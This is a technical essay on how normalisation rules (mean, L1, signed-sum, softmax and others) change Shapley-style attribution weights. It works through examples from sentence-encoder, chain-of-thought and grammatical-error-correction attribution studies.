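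### Dividing by the sentence average

One common way to adjust for sentence length is mean normalisation, which divides each token's weight by the average weight in its sentence. Kurita, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023) used it in *Contrastive Learning-based Sentence Encoders Implicitly Weight Informative Words* to compare words from sentences of different lengths. They studied sentence encoders, which turn a whole sentence into an embedding, and asked whether contrastive learning makes these encoders give more weight to informative words. Contrastive learning, a common way to train them, moves the embeddings of similar sentences together and those of dissimilar sentences apart.

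An embedding has hundreds of numbers, so there is no single score to divide. They computed a word's attribution for each number in the sentence embedding and combined these attributions with a norm, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. They then divided by the sentence average:

cᵢ = √( Σₖ φᵢₖ² )

c′ᵢ = cᵢ / [ (1/n) × Σⱼ cⱼ ]

Here φᵢₖ is the attribution of word i for the k-th number in the embedding. One version of the weights used PartitionSHAP with mask tokens, and the other used Integrated Gradients with padding tokens as the baseline. For Integrated Gradients, the norm also covered every number in the word's input vector.

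Their main measure of informativeness was information gain, the difference between the distribution of words in sentences that contain a given word and the distribution of words overall. Knowing that a sentence contains "the" gives almost no information about its other words, so "the" has a small information gain, while "NLP" has a large one. They also used self-information, −log P(w), which is higher for rarer words. They then fitted a straight line to the word weights and recorded R², the share of the variation in the weights that the measure explains.

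The experiments covered nine sentence encoders and the three pre-trained models behind them (BERT, RoBERTa and MPNet). There were four datasets: STS-B, STS12, Wikipedia sentences and NLI, a collection of sentences for testing logical inference. For information gain on STS-B, R² in percent was:

| Encoder | Integrated Gradients, before contrastive training | Integrated Gradients, after | SHAP, before | SHAP, after |
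|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised SimCSE-BERT | 0.0 | 32.4 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Supervised SimCSE-BERT | 0.0 | 30.8 | 0.0 | 19.1 |
| DiffCSE-BERT | 0.0 | 31.6 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| SBERT | 24.4 | 22.9 | 0.5 | 10.7 |
| Unsupervised SimCSE-RoBERTa | 2.0 | 29.7 | 1.3 | 11.2 |
| Supervised SimCSE-RoBERTa | 2.0 | 29.1 | 1.3 | 14.5 |
| DiffCSE-RoBERTa | 2.0 | 28.4 | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| SRoBERTa | 4.2 | 31.4 | 0.0 | 14.4 |
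| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.6 | 21.6 | 0.7 | 30.8 |

With Integrated Gradients, R² rises for every encoder except SBERT. The same model can have different "before" figures because the encoders use different outputs. SBERT averages the vectors from all positions, and BERT's averaged vectors already had an R² of 24.4% without contrastive training.

The SHAP results are much less uniform. For unsupervised SimCSE-BERT on STS-B, R² is 32.4% with Integrated Gradients and 1.2% with SHAP. On the other three datasets, the encoder's R² is 35% to 39% with Integrated Gradients and 0.9% to 1.3% with SHAP. Kurita and colleagues put the Integrated Gradients results in the main text, partly because other researchers had called SHAP unreliable.

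A method's general reputation is a weak reason to prefer its result when two methods conflict. The two versions differed in their baselines, their use of gradients or masks, and the norm. For example, suppose two numbers in a word's input vector contribute +3 and −3 to the same number in the sentence embedding. The norm for Integrated Gradients includes both and gives about 4.2, while in an attribution for the whole word they could cancel to zero. The data don't show which difference caused the gap. Both methods support the claim that contrastive training emphasises informative words for several encoders, including supervised SimCSE-BERT and all-mpnet-base-v2, but they don't both support it for unsupervised SimCSE-BERT.

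The norm also discards the sign. If one word moves the embedding by (3, 4) and another by (−3, −4), both get a weight of 5, although together they don't move it. The weights measure how strongly each word moves the embedding, but they are no longer shares of a total. Kurita and colleagues suggest looking for a way to combine attributions that better preserves additivity.

There is a good argument for dividing by the sentence average when an encoder averages fixed word vectors and absent words contribute zero. Every word's norm then contains the factor 1/n, where n is the number of words in the sentence. The sentence average contains the same factor, so dividing cancels it. But unsupervised SimCSE-BERT takes its embedding from a single position instead of averaging over all positions, so this argument doesn't directly apply.

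The paper reports no results for unnormalised weights, so it doesn't show how much the division changed. Within a sentence, the division changes only the unit, because every weight has the same divisor. It matters only when the regression pools words from different sentences. Kurita and colleagues also assume a fixed sentence length in their proof and leave the effect of text length to future work.

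### What mean normalisation leaves uncorrected

Mean normalisation makes the average weight 1 at every sentence length, but the range of possible weights still depends on length. The weights add up to n, the number of tokens, so a token's largest possible weight is n, reached when every other token has zero. A weight of 8 is therefore impossible in a five-token sentence, while in a 50-token sentence it means one token has 16% of the total.

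L1 normalisation has the opposite defect. Its largest possible absolute share is 1 at every length, but the average absolute share is 1/n. For non-negative weights, the two rules differ only by a factor of n:

mean-normalised weight = n × L1 share

Take an invented additive score in which one token is worth 0.5 and every other token is worth 0.05:

| Measure | 10 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
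| Attribution of the important token | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| L1 share | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| Mean-normalised weight | 5.3 | 9.2 |

The mean-normalised weight approaches 10 as the text grows, because the important token has ten times the value of each other token. The weight is lower in short texts because the token's own value of 0.5 raises the mean it is divided by. Mean normalisation works fairly well here if both texts are long and their other tokens have similar values.

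Both L1 and mean normalisation distort a token's weight when the extra words are irrelevant. In the noise example, the important token's true attribution stays at 0.5 when the number of irrelevant tokens rises from 10 to 200. Its L1 share falls from 0.86 to 0.24, which makes it appear less than a third as important. Its mean-normalised weight rises from about 9.5 to 48, which makes it appear five times as important.

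The divisor also depends on the weights of the other words in the sentence, so a word's normalised weight can change even when the sentence length and the word's own effect stay the same. In a hypothetical five-word sentence, a word with an unnormalised weight of 3 has a normalised weight of 2.1 if the other four words have unnormalised weights of 1, and 1.4 if they have unnormalised weights of 2.

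A threshold on the normalised weight can also credit a passage that the model didn't use. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) uses such a threshold to decide which of k passages in a prompt a model drew on. In one version, based on TokenShapley, it sets negative token scores to zero, adds up the rest within each passage and divides by the total. A passage counts as a source if its share is at least 1/k, which is equivalent to a mean-normalised weight of at least 1. A share of 0.3 is therefore too low when there are two passages but high enough when there are 20. Because the shares add up to 1, at least one passage always passes, even if the model ignored the prompt and answered from memory.

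Rescaling each sentence's scores to run from 0 to 1 doesn't remove the effect of length either. *Assessing Word Importance Using Models Trained for Semantic Tasks* (Javorský, Bojar and Yvon, 2023) does this to scores from a model that learned which words it could mask without changing a prediction, and the financial-news version of TokenSHAP does it for each prompt. With this rescaling, the top word in a sentence gets 1 even if no word in it matters much.

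This could matter for the prompt-shortening method in *FrugalPrompt* (2025), which scores each sentence's tokens separately, rescales the scores in the same way, ranks the tokens of all sentences together, and keeps only the top-ranked share. Barring ties, one token in each sentence gets the maximum score, which is a third of the tokens in a three-token sentence but a thirtieth of those in a 30-token sentence. A short aside such as "Thanks again!" will therefore have a token at the top of the ranking.

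### Measurements from 2026

The clearest recent measurement of a length effect concerns steps of reasoning instead of tokens. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They split the prompt, the reasoning and the answer into units, removed one unit at a time and measured the change in the log-probability of each later unit. To avoid favouring long units, they averaged the log-probability over the tokens of the later unit. They then calculated the average absolute score over all pairs of units, shown here for two of their four models:

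| Dataset | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.210 | 0.074 |
| MATH500 (harder mathematics) | 0.082 | 0.052 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 0.079 | 0.048 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 0.046 | 0.053 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 0.032 | 0.020 |

Wei and colleagues report that the average generally falls as the number of units rises. GSM8K has the shortest reasoning and the highest averages, while GPQA and ZebraLogic tend to have the longest reasoning. Similarly, the model with the shortest reasoning had the highest averages. One exception is Qwen3-8B, whose average is slightly higher on ZebraLogic than on MATH500.

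These are leave-one-out scores, so the efficiency axiom doesn't make their average fall as the number of units grows. Length also varies with the subject and difficulty of the questions, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of length. Another result in the paper suggests a partial explanation. A step mainly affects the next few steps, and a long chain of reasoning contains many more pairs of distant steps. The average over all pairs can therefore fall even if each step affects its neighbours as strongly as before.

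The same arithmetic produced a misleading pattern within single chains of reasoning. When Wei and colleagues averaged each step's influence over all later steps, influence often rose steeply towards the end of the chain. This happened because an early step has many distant successors that it hardly affects, and the average includes them all. Giving nearby steps more weight removed the rise.

Two other papers from 2026 describe a similar problem, which they call dilution. One of them, *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, examines how to find the training documents that influenced a model's output. Averaging the scores of all the tokens in a document hid the few influential ones, and the search had a recall of only 0.01. Keeping only the most influential tokens improved the results.

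*Focus-LIME* (2026) uses the term "attribution dilution" for long prompts. It tested LIME on contracts and scientific papers, using GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, and measured how much the output changed after removing the highest-ranked parts of the text. Ordinary LIME scored exactly 0 in every setting. Focus-LIME, which first narrows the text to a relevant region and attributes only within it, scored between 0.06 and 0.79. Gradual dilution would more likely produce low scores than exact zeros, so ordinary LIME probably failed because it had too few samples for such long texts.

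## Why does the size of the sentence score matter?

The attributions in two sentences of equal length can add up to very different totals. Suppose a token has an attribution of 0.2. If the attributions in its sentence add up to 1.0 and none is negative, the token accounts for a fifth of the total. If they add up to −0.05, the token raised the score even though the score fell overall, and the ratio 0.2 / −0.05 = −4 makes no sense as a share.

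*Improving Explainability of Sentence-level Metrics via Edit-level Attribution for Grammatical Error Correction* (Goto, Vasselli and Watanabe, 2024) uses these two totals to argue for normalisation. It divides each sentence's score among the edits made by a program that corrects grammatical mistakes. The players are edits instead of tokens, but the mathematics is the same. A revised version with the same title (Goto, Vasselli and Watanabe, 2025) replaces the −0.05 with 0.4, so that 0.2 is half of the total.

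Without normalisation, an attribution of 0.2 means that the edit raised the score by 0.2 on average, in either sentence. Normalised attributions instead measure how large the edit's effect was compared with the other edits in its sentence. Pooling raw attributions to measure this relative effect introduces *magnitude bias*, where sentences whose scores moved a lot supply the largest attributions and dominate the average.

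### Dividing a correction score among edits

The total to divide is the difference between the metric's score for the corrected sentence H and its score for the source sentence S:

ΔM = M(H|S) − M(S|S)

A coalition is a set of edits applied to the source, so the baseline is the uncorrected sentence and no mask tokens are needed. In the paper's example, a program changes "A job is performed by him" to "The work was performed by him", and the score falls from 0.80 to 0.75. The edit "A → The" gets 0.2, "job → work" gets 0.1 and "is → was" gets −0.35.

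Some coalitions still produce awkward sentences. For example, a program may turn "model 's prediction" into "prediction of the model" through two edits that make sense only together, but the calculation also scores the sentence with only one of them applied. Mistakes the program missed get no attribution because they are present in every coalition.

Goto and colleagues used two test sets, CoNLL-2014, which favours minimal corrections, and JFLEG, which allows freer rewriting for fluency. Five systems produced the corrections: two versions of GECToR, which tags words with the changes they need, and BART, T5 and GPT-4o mini, which write out the corrected sentence. They computed exact Shapley values for sentences with up to 10 edits, over 97% of the total, and raised the limit to 15 in the revised version.

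All three metrics score a correction without a human-written answer to compare it with:

- SOME, which its developers fitted to human ratings, is a weighted average of grammaticality (0.55), fluency (0.43) and meaning preservation (0.02).
- IMPARA combines a check on whether the meaning has survived with an estimate of quality.
- Perplexity measures how improbable GPT-2 finds the sentence. The study used negative perplexity, so that higher is better.

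### One comma under three metrics

Goto and colleagues apply L1 normalisation after computing the Shapley values:

φᵢ(norm) = φᵢ / Σⱼ |φⱼ|

Their example is "Further more by these evidence u will agree", which a system corrected to "Further more , with this evidence , you will agree ." Each metric has one column for the Shapley values and one for the normalised values:

| Edit | SOME | SOME, L1 | IMPARA | IMPARA, L1 | Perplexity | Perplexity, L1 |
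|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first comma | 0.068 | 0.229 | 0.068 | 0.090 | 250.7 | 0.198 |
| by → with | 0.064 | 0.215 | 0.029 | 0.039 | 103.8 | 0.082 |
| these → this | 0.033 | 0.111 | 0.124 | 0.163 | 216.0 | 0.171 |
| second comma | 0.038 | 0.126 | 0.145 | 0.191 | 67.4 | 0.053 |
| u → you | 0.066 | 0.220 | −0.361 | −0.475 | 366.6 | 0.290 |
| full stop | 0.030 | 0.099 | −0.033 | −0.043 | 261.5 | 0.207 |
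| Total | 0.298 | 1 | −0.027 | −0.036 | 1266.3 | 1 |

SOME and IMPARA both give the first comma an attribution of 0.068, but its normalised value is 0.229 for SOME and 0.090 for IMPARA. The normalised values differ because each attribution is divided by the sum of the absolute attributions, which is about 0.298 for SOME and 0.760 for IMPARA. This sum equals the size of the total only when all the attributions have the same sign. In this sentence, IMPARA has large positive and negative attributions that nearly cancel, so its divisor is larger than SOME's even though its total is closer to zero.

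The raw perplexity values are on a much larger scale, so they can't be meaningfully compared with the others. L1 normalisation removes the difference in scale, and the comma's share is then 0.198, close to its share under SOME.

Magnitude bias can also arise within a single metric. In JFLEG sentences with 10 to 15 edits, the average absolute attribution for perplexity was 34.5, with a standard deviation of 59.5. The six edits in the example average 211, so in a plain average of raw values, each would count about six times as much as a typical edit from those sentences.

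### Cancellation near a zero total

IMPARA's positive attributions in the example add up to 0.367 and its negative ones to −0.394, so they nearly cancel and the total is −0.027. Signed-sum normalisation divides by this small total and gives "u → you" a share of about +13, although this edit lowered the score most. The four edits that raised the score get negative shares, from −1.1 to −5.3. The six shares still add up to 1, so checking the sum would not reveal the problem.

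These shares are also unstable. Suppose the corrected sentence had scored slightly higher and every other coalition had kept its score. Each of the six Shapley values would rise by a sixth of the difference:

| Score of the corrected sentence | Total | Shapley value of "u → you" | L1 | Signed-sum share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (actual) | −0.027 | −0.361 | −0.475 | +13.3 |
| 0.020 (hypothetical) | −0.007 | −0.358 | −0.467 | +49.7 |
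| 0.054 (hypothetical) | +0.027 | −0.352 | −0.452 | −13.1 |

The Shapley value and the L1 value hardly change. The signed-sum share almost quadruples and then switches sign, because the total passes through zero.

The *Analysis Introduction* in the documentation for gec-metrics, a software library that Goto co-wrote, gives this example with more digits. The uncorrected sentence scored 0.0272 and the total is −0.0272, so the corrected sentence scored exactly 0. *Grammatical Error Correction Evaluation by Optimally Transporting Edit Representation* (2026) describes IMPARA as checking that the meaning is intact before it estimates quality, and a failed check would explain an exact zero. If that is what happened, any rejected correction of this sentence would have had the same total, whatever its edits, and dividing by the total would mean dividing by the uncorrected sentence's score.

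Goto and colleagues point out that penalising "u → you" contradicts human intuition, and they reasonably blame the metric instead of the attribution method.

An earlier paper in Japanese, *文法誤り訂正における参照なし評価尺度を用いた分析的評価法* (Goto and Watanabe, 2024), reports an even more extreme case, in which a correction has an IMPARA total of −0.0004 but its edit "only → just" has a Shapley value of −0.155. The edit's signed-sum share would be nearly +400, while its L1 value is about −0.5. Goto and Watanabe warn against comparing one edit's raw values under different metrics, because the totals differ in size, but say that different edits can be compared under one metric. The later study introduced L1 normalisation to make comparison across metrics possible.

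### The Add and Sub baselines

The study compares Shapley values with two simpler methods. Add applies each edit alone to the source and records the change in the score. Sub removes each edit alone from the corrected sentence, which is leave-one-out for edits. Neither method's values necessarily add up to the total change, ΔM, so Goto and colleagues multiply them all by ΔM / Σφⱼ. This is signed-sum normalisation followed by multiplication by the total, and it fails in the same way when the values nearly cancel.

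The invented example "not very good" shows what can go wrong, if each word counts as an edit that inserts it into an empty text:

| Method | "not" | "very" | "good" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add, before rescaling | −0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Add, after rescaling | 0.1 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| Sub, before rescaling | −1.3 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −1.3 |
| Sub, after rescaling | −0.3 | 0.023 | −0.023 | −0.3 |
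| Shapley value | −0.733 | 0.067 | 0.367 | −0.3 |

Add's values sum to 0.6 but the total is −0.3, so normalising multiplies each value by −0.5. The sum property then holds, but the signs are reversed. "Good" gets a negative value even though it raises the score when it stands alone, and "not" gets a positive one.

The library's code for both methods, in *gec_metrics.analysis.attributor.add* and *gec_metrics.analysis.attributor.sub*, makes an exception only when the sum is exactly zero, in which case it gives every edit a score of zero. It still rescales the scores when the sum is 0.000001 or has the wrong sign. L1 normalisation afterwards removes the effect of the multiplier's size but not of its sign. Some of the disagreements the study counts against Add and Sub may therefore come from the rescaling. Goto and colleagues don't report how often the multiplier was negative.

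### The consistency test

To test faithfulness, Goto and colleagues computed an attribution for each edit, then merged all the edits with the same sign into one and ran the attribution again. In their example, "A → The" and "job → work" have attributions of 0.2 and 0.1, so the merged edit should get 0.3. They checked whether the signs matched and how closely the sizes correlated. Shapley values were more consistent than Add and Sub across the test sets and metrics. Sub also did well, but its rank correlation sometimes dropped, including for IMPARA.

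A merged phrase's Shapley value doesn't have to equal the sum of its words' values exactly, because edits can have joint effects. In "not very good", the merged phrase "very good" gets slightly more than the sum for its two words. The gap is larger for Sub on the same text, where the values for "not" and "good" add up to −0.323 but the two words get −0.45 when merged.

The test is a weak measure of faithfulness, though, because it compares a method only with itself. A rule that ignored the individual edits and split the total equally would pass perfectly, because all its values would have the same sign and the single merged edit would get the whole total. Any method whose values add up to the total has the same advantage in sentences where all the edits have values of the same sign, as they do for SOME in the example. The result does support the narrower conclusion that Shapley values depend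 less than Add and Sub on whether neighbouring changes count as one edit or several.

### Agreement with human judgements

The 2024 study also compared the sign of each attribution with a label. The label marked an edit as valid if it appeared in a human-written reference correction and invalid otherwise. The signs agreed with the labels about 70% of the time. This figure probably overstates the method's accuracy, because for each sentence the study used the reference that agreed best with the attributions. CoNLL-2014 had two references per sentence and JFLEG had four.

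The revised version adds direct judgements from SEEDA, a dataset in which annotators marked individual edits as valid or invalid. On 841 corrections of 200 sentences, agreement with these judgements was between 60% and 70%. Goto and colleagues compare this with 50% for random guessing, but the share of valid edits is a better baseline. If annotators had accepted 65% of the edits, a rule that approved every edit would agree with them 65% of the time.

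The two kinds of label also rank the metrics in opposite orders. IMPARA agreed best with the direct judgements, followed by SOME and then perplexity, while perplexity agreed best with the reference-based labels and IMPARA agreed least. Reference-based labels are therefore a poor guide to which metric people would agree with.

Goto and colleagues then tested whether the size of a normalised value is informative. They counted only edits with an absolute L1 value below a threshold, which they raised in steps from 0.1 to 1. Agreement increased as they included larger values, and they conclude that the size is meaningful. However, the size also depends on the number of edits, since the average absolute value is 0.5 in a sentence with two edits and 0.1 in a sentence with ten. The higher thresholds therefore add many edits from lightly corrected sentences, which may be easier to judge.

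Goto and colleagues stress that they aim to explain the metric's decisions, so a disagreement with people can also come from an error in the metric, as with "u → you". *Reliability Crisis of Reference-free Metrics for Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) examines this problem further. It grew out of a workshop on metric hacking, which means raising a metric's score without making better corrections, and extends that discussion to more metrics.

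### Sampling errors as large as the values

Exact calculation took about 30 seconds per sentence beyond 11 edits, so Goto and colleagues also tried permutation sampling with 64 orders. They tested it on JFLEG sentences with 10 to 15 edits, where they could still compute the exact values for comparison:

| Metric | Average absolute Shapley value | Average error, 2024 | Average error, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
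| SOME | 0.019 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| IMPARA | 0.052 | 0.066 | 0.074 |
| Perplexity | 34.5 | 17.5 | 19.6 |

For IMPARA, the average error is larger than the average value. Giving every edit a value of zero would have produced an error of 0.052, which is lower than the error of the sampled values. Goto and colleagues suggest that IMPARA's scores vary too little for a small sample to measure an edit's impact, but scores that vary little should also produce small errors.

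The errors are surprisingly large for 64 orders. Averaging 64 independent orders reduces the standard deviation to an eighth of that for a single order. An average error of 0.066 would therefore require the effect of a typical edit to have a standard deviation of at least 0.53 across orders. IMPARA scores range from 0 to 1, so the score would have to make several very large jumps in every sentence.

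A fault in the library's code could explain this. The function *gec_metrics.analysis.attributor.shapley_sampling* shuffles a single list of edits and stores that same list 64 times, instead of storing a copy after each shuffle. All 64 stored orders are therefore identical to the last one, so the estimate uses only one order. The experiments may have used different code, but errors of this size fit one order much better than 64. Until someone repeats the test, its result is poor evidence about how well sampling works for IMPARA.

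### What L1 normalisation discards

L1 normalisation keeps the sign of each attribution and the ratios within a sentence, but discards how much the sentence score moved. If a sentence has two edits with attributions of 0.4 and 0.1, they become 0.8 and 0.2, and so do attributions of 0.004 and 0.001. The smaller attributions may be nothing but estimation noise, yet after normalisation they look the same as the larger ones. A sentence with a single edit always gets 1 or −1, however small the effect.

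This affects the study's corpus results, which treat positive attributions as correct edits and negative ones as mistakes. For each type of error, such as spelling or prepositions, precision is

Precision = Φ₊ / (Φ₊ + |Φ₋|)

where Φ₊ and Φ₋ are the sums of the positive and negative normalised values over all sentences. Suppose a preposition edit has 0.4 in one sentence, next to an edit with 0.1, and another has −0.004 in a second sentence, next to an edit with 0.001. The normalised values for the prepositions are 0.8 and −0.8, so precision is 50%. With the raw values it would be 99%. Neither figure is wrong: the normalised one gives both sentences equal weight, and the raw one weights them by how far their scores moved.

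On JFLEG with SOME as the metric, GPT-4o mini had the highest average score, 0.841, but T5 appeared to have better precision on more types of error despite an average of 0.803. Goto and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o mini overcorrects, making many edits, some of them harmful. L1 normalisation may also contribute, since a system gets no extra precision for improving a sentence a lot instead of a little.

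The same study averaged the normalised values for each type of error and found that the metrics tend to give little weight to orthography, such as capital letters and spacing. Those averages measure an edit's importance relative to the other edits in its sentence. An orthographic edit could have the same raw effect everywhere and still get a low average if it usually occurs beside edits with larger effects.

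*Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs* (2025) uses a similar rule for a different purpose. It studies models that write computer programs, before and after researchers edit the model's knowledge. The success rate is the rate C at which the model produces a program that compiles, multiplied by the rate Q at which it succeeds once a program compiles. The two Shapley values of the change are

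φ_C = (C₁ − C₀) × (Q₀ + Q₁) / 2

φ_Q = (Q₁ − Q₀) × (C₀ + C₁) / 2

where 0 marks the original model and 1 the edited one. The paper then reports |φ_C| / (|φ_C| + |φ_Q|) as a percentage. With invented rates, suppose C falls from 0.8 to 0.6 while Q rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The success rate falls from 0.40 to 0.36, with φ_C = −0.11 and φ_Q = 0.07. Compilation gets 61%, where signed-sum normalisation would give it 275%. The percentage always stays between 0 and 100, but it drops the sign as well as the size, so a reader can't tell that Q improved.

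The gec-metrics library avoids this loss for its Shapley values. Its shared attribution code, *gec_metrics.analysis.attributor.base*, returns the raw attributions with the total and the source sentence's score, and leaves L1 normalisation to the user. In the IMPARA example, a reader can use this output to compute both the −0.475 for "u → you" and the 0.760 behind it, and to see that the score changed by only 0.027.

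## What does each normalisation rule do to the weights?

L1 normalisation is one of about ten common ways to rescale attributions. Most divide each attribution by a quantity computed from the same sentence, and some change the attributions first, for example by setting negative ones to zero.

Two invented sentences show how much the choice of rule matters. Sentence A has three tokens with attributions (0.6, 0.2, −0.1), and sentence B has six with attributions (0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, −0.4, −0.4). In both, the first token raises the score by 0.6 on average. In the formulas below, T is the sum of the attributions (0.7 in A and 0.1 in B), M is the sum of their absolute values (0.9 in A and 1.7 in B), n is the number of tokens, and "min" is the lowest attribution in the sentence.

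| Rule | Weight of token i | First token in A | First token in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rescaling | φᵢ | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Signed sum | φᵢ / T | 0.86 | 6.0 |
| L1 | φᵢ / M | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| L2 | φᵢ / √(Σ φⱼ²) | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| Largest absolute value | φᵢ / max abs(φⱼ) | 1 | 1 |
| Mean normalisation | abs(φᵢ) / (M / n) | 2.0 | 2.12 |
| Min-shift | (φᵢ − min) / Σ (φⱼ − min) | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Softmax | exp(φᵢ) / Σ exp(φⱼ) | 0.46 | 0.28 |
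| Clipping | max(φᵢ, 0) / Σ max(φⱼ, 0) | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Ranks | position, from highest to lowest | 1 | 1 |

Five rules give the first token more weight in A, two give it more weight in B, and three give it the same weight in both. The two tokens at −0.4 cause the largest disagreement between the rules. They cancel most of the positive attributions in B, leaving a total of 0.1, so signed-sum normalisation gives the first token a weight of 6.0. L1 normalisation adds their absolute values to the divisor, which reduces the first token's weight to 0.35.

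L2 normalisation reduces weights less than L1 does when many tokens share the effect. If 100 tokens have equal attributions, each gets 0.01 under L1 and 0.1 under L2. Each gets 1 under mean normalisation or division by the largest absolute value.

All these weights are correct, but each rule compares the token with something different. L1 normalisation compares the token's effect with all the effects in the sentence, upward and downward, while clipping compares it with the upward effects only. Dividing by the largest absolute value compares the token with the strongest one in its sentence, which in both A and B is the first token itself.

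The rules differ even more in how they weight the two tokens at −0.4. Mean normalisation uses absolute values, so it gives each of them a weight of 1.41, which is among the highest in the sentence and four times the 0.35 it gives the tokens at 0.1. Min-shift and clipping both give the tokens at −0.4 a weight of zero.

### What each rule preserves

The next table lists which properties of the original Shapley values each normalisation rule preserves. "Total" means efficiency. "Additivity" is the Shapley axiom, which *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) extends to multiplication by constants and calls linearity. The last column shows whether the weights stay stable when positive and negative attributions nearly cancel.

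| Rule | Order within the sentence | Sign | Zero for a token without effect | Total | Additivity | Stable when T is near zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rescaling | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Signed sum | Only if T > 0 | Only if T > 0 | Yes | No | No | No |
| L1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| L2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Largest absolute value | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
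| Mean normalisation | By absolute value | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Min-shift | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Softmax | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Clipping | Among positive values | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Ranks | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes |

**Order and sign under signed sum.** If the total T is negative, dividing by it flips the sign of each Shapley value and reverses their order, so φᵢ > φⱼ becomes φᵢ/T < φⱼ/T. In the invented example "not very good", the Shapley values of −0.733, 0.067 and 0.367 add up to −0.3, and signed-sum normalisation turns them into 2.44, −0.22 and −1.22. These numbers make sense as shares of the fall in the score, since "not" caused the fall. But if an analyst pools them with shares from sentences whose scores rose, a positive share means opposite things in different sentences.

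Dividing by the total T is unstable when T is close to zero, as the IMPARA example showed. A small change δ in T changes φᵢ/T by roughly φᵢδ/T², which grows without limit as T approaches zero. The L1 divisor M is close to zero only if every attribution is. In that case, L1, L2 and the other rules that divide by the size of the attributions magnify noise, while softmax gives every token a weight of about 1/n.

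**Zero for a token without effect.** Suppose sentence A gains a fourth token with an attribution of exactly zero. Min-shift gives this token a weight of 0.09, while the token that lowered the score gets zero. Softmax gives the new token 0.20, because exp(0) = 1. Adding the token also lowers the first token's weight from 0.70 to 0.64 under min-shift and from 0.46 to 0.37 under softmax, and raises it from 2.0 to 2.67 under mean normalisation. Signed sum, L1, L2, division by the largest absolute value and clipping all leave the first token's weight unchanged.

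None of these rules preserves additivity. Doubling a score is the same as adding it to itself, so additivity requires the weights to double. But doubling every attribution also doubles T, M and the other divisors, so the weights stay the same. Ranks don't change either. Softmax weights do change, but they still add up to 1, not the 2 that additivity requires.

For example, suppose a reward is the sum of a helpfulness score and a politeness score, and a text has two tokens with attributions of (0.6, 0.2) for helpfulness and (0.1, 0.1) for politeness. L1 normalisation turns these into (0.75, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5). The reward's attributions are (0.7, 0.3), which L1 normalisation leaves unchanged. The first token's 0.7 is neither the sum nor the average of 0.75 and 0.5. An analyst who wants a more convenient unit can keep the attributions additive by dividing them all by one constant, chosen in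 advance and used for every sentence and model.

L1 values add up to T/M, which is 0.78 in sentence A and 0.06 in sentence B. The closer this sum is to zero, the more the positive and negative effects cancelled.

For signed sum, L1, L2 and division by the largest absolute value, a reader can recover the attributions by multiplying the weights by the divisor, if the paper reports it. With softmax, a reader can recover the difference between two attributions by taking the logarithm of the ratio of their weights. In sentence A, log(0.46/0.31) is 0.4, the difference between 0.6 and 0.2. Softmax discards the zero point, so (0.6, 0.2, −0.1) and (0.9, 0.5, 0.2) give identical weights. Clipping discards the negative values, and mean normalisation discards the signs.

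Converting scores to ranks discards their sizes. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026), which compares explanation methods for models of relational databases, points out that a column can have a similar rank under two methods but vastly different scores. Most of the methods gave nearly all columns very low scores, so many ranks separated columns that hardly mattered. Ranking can also separate equal scores. The study broke ties alphabetically, which is harmless if everyone knows about it. In sentence B, any such rule would put the three tokens tied at 0.1 in second, third and fourth place.

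### Shares between 0 and 1

Several of these rules exist because people want percentages, and signed attributions don't readily give them. Riday, Shajalal and Stevens (2026), in *A Characterized Softmax for Distributing Standing Across Multiple Affiliations*, prove that dividing positive and negative values by the same number can't put them all between 0 and 1. The paper is about dividing a person's standing among several groups, such as a legislator's committees, but the proof also applies to tokens. A positive attribution divided by d can be between 0 and 1 only if d is positive, and a negative attribution only if d is negative, so no d works for a sentence in which one token raises the score and another lowers it.

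In sentence B, L1 normalisation gives each token with an attribution of −0.4 a value of −0.235, which is not a percentage in the ordinary sense. This doesn't make L1 normalisation wrong. Min-shift, clipping and softmax produce numbers between 0 and 1 because they change the attributions before dividing.

Riday and colleagues use softmax with an adjustable constant β, which makes the weight of item i proportional to exp(βφᵢ). They prove that, under certain conditions on the groups, only this form meets their requirements. One requirement is that every group a person belongs to gets a positive weight. This is reasonable for membership, since a legislator still sits on a committee where she has no influence, but for tokens it contradicts the null-player axiom.

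The constant β also strongly affects the result. With β = 1, the first token gets 0.46 in sentence A and 0.28 in sentence B. With β = 10, it gets 0.98 in both. With β = 20, it gets more than 0.999 in both but slightly more in B, which reverses the comparison. Changing the unit of the score has the same effect as changing β. Measuring probability in percentage points instead of fractions multiplies every attribution by 100, and softmax then gives almost all the weight to one token. Softmax weights are therefore hard to interpret unless the analyst reports both β and the unit.

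### Signed-sum normalisation in NeuroGame Transformer

Bouchaffra, Ykhlef and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroGame Transformer*, use signed-sum normalisation inside a language model instead of in an explanation of one. Their model replaces ordinary attention with weights based on game theory. For each token it estimates a Shapley value and a Banzhaf value, divides each by the plain sum over all tokens, and mixes the two:

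Jᵢ = λᵢ × φᵢ / Σφⱼ + (1 − λᵢ) × βᵢ / Σβⱼ

Here βᵢ is the Banzhaf value, and λᵢ is a number between 0 and 1 that the model learns to compute for each token. The model then combines Jᵢ with terms for pairs of tokens to set how active the token should be. Bouchaffra and colleagues give no reason for the division and require only that the sums are not zero.

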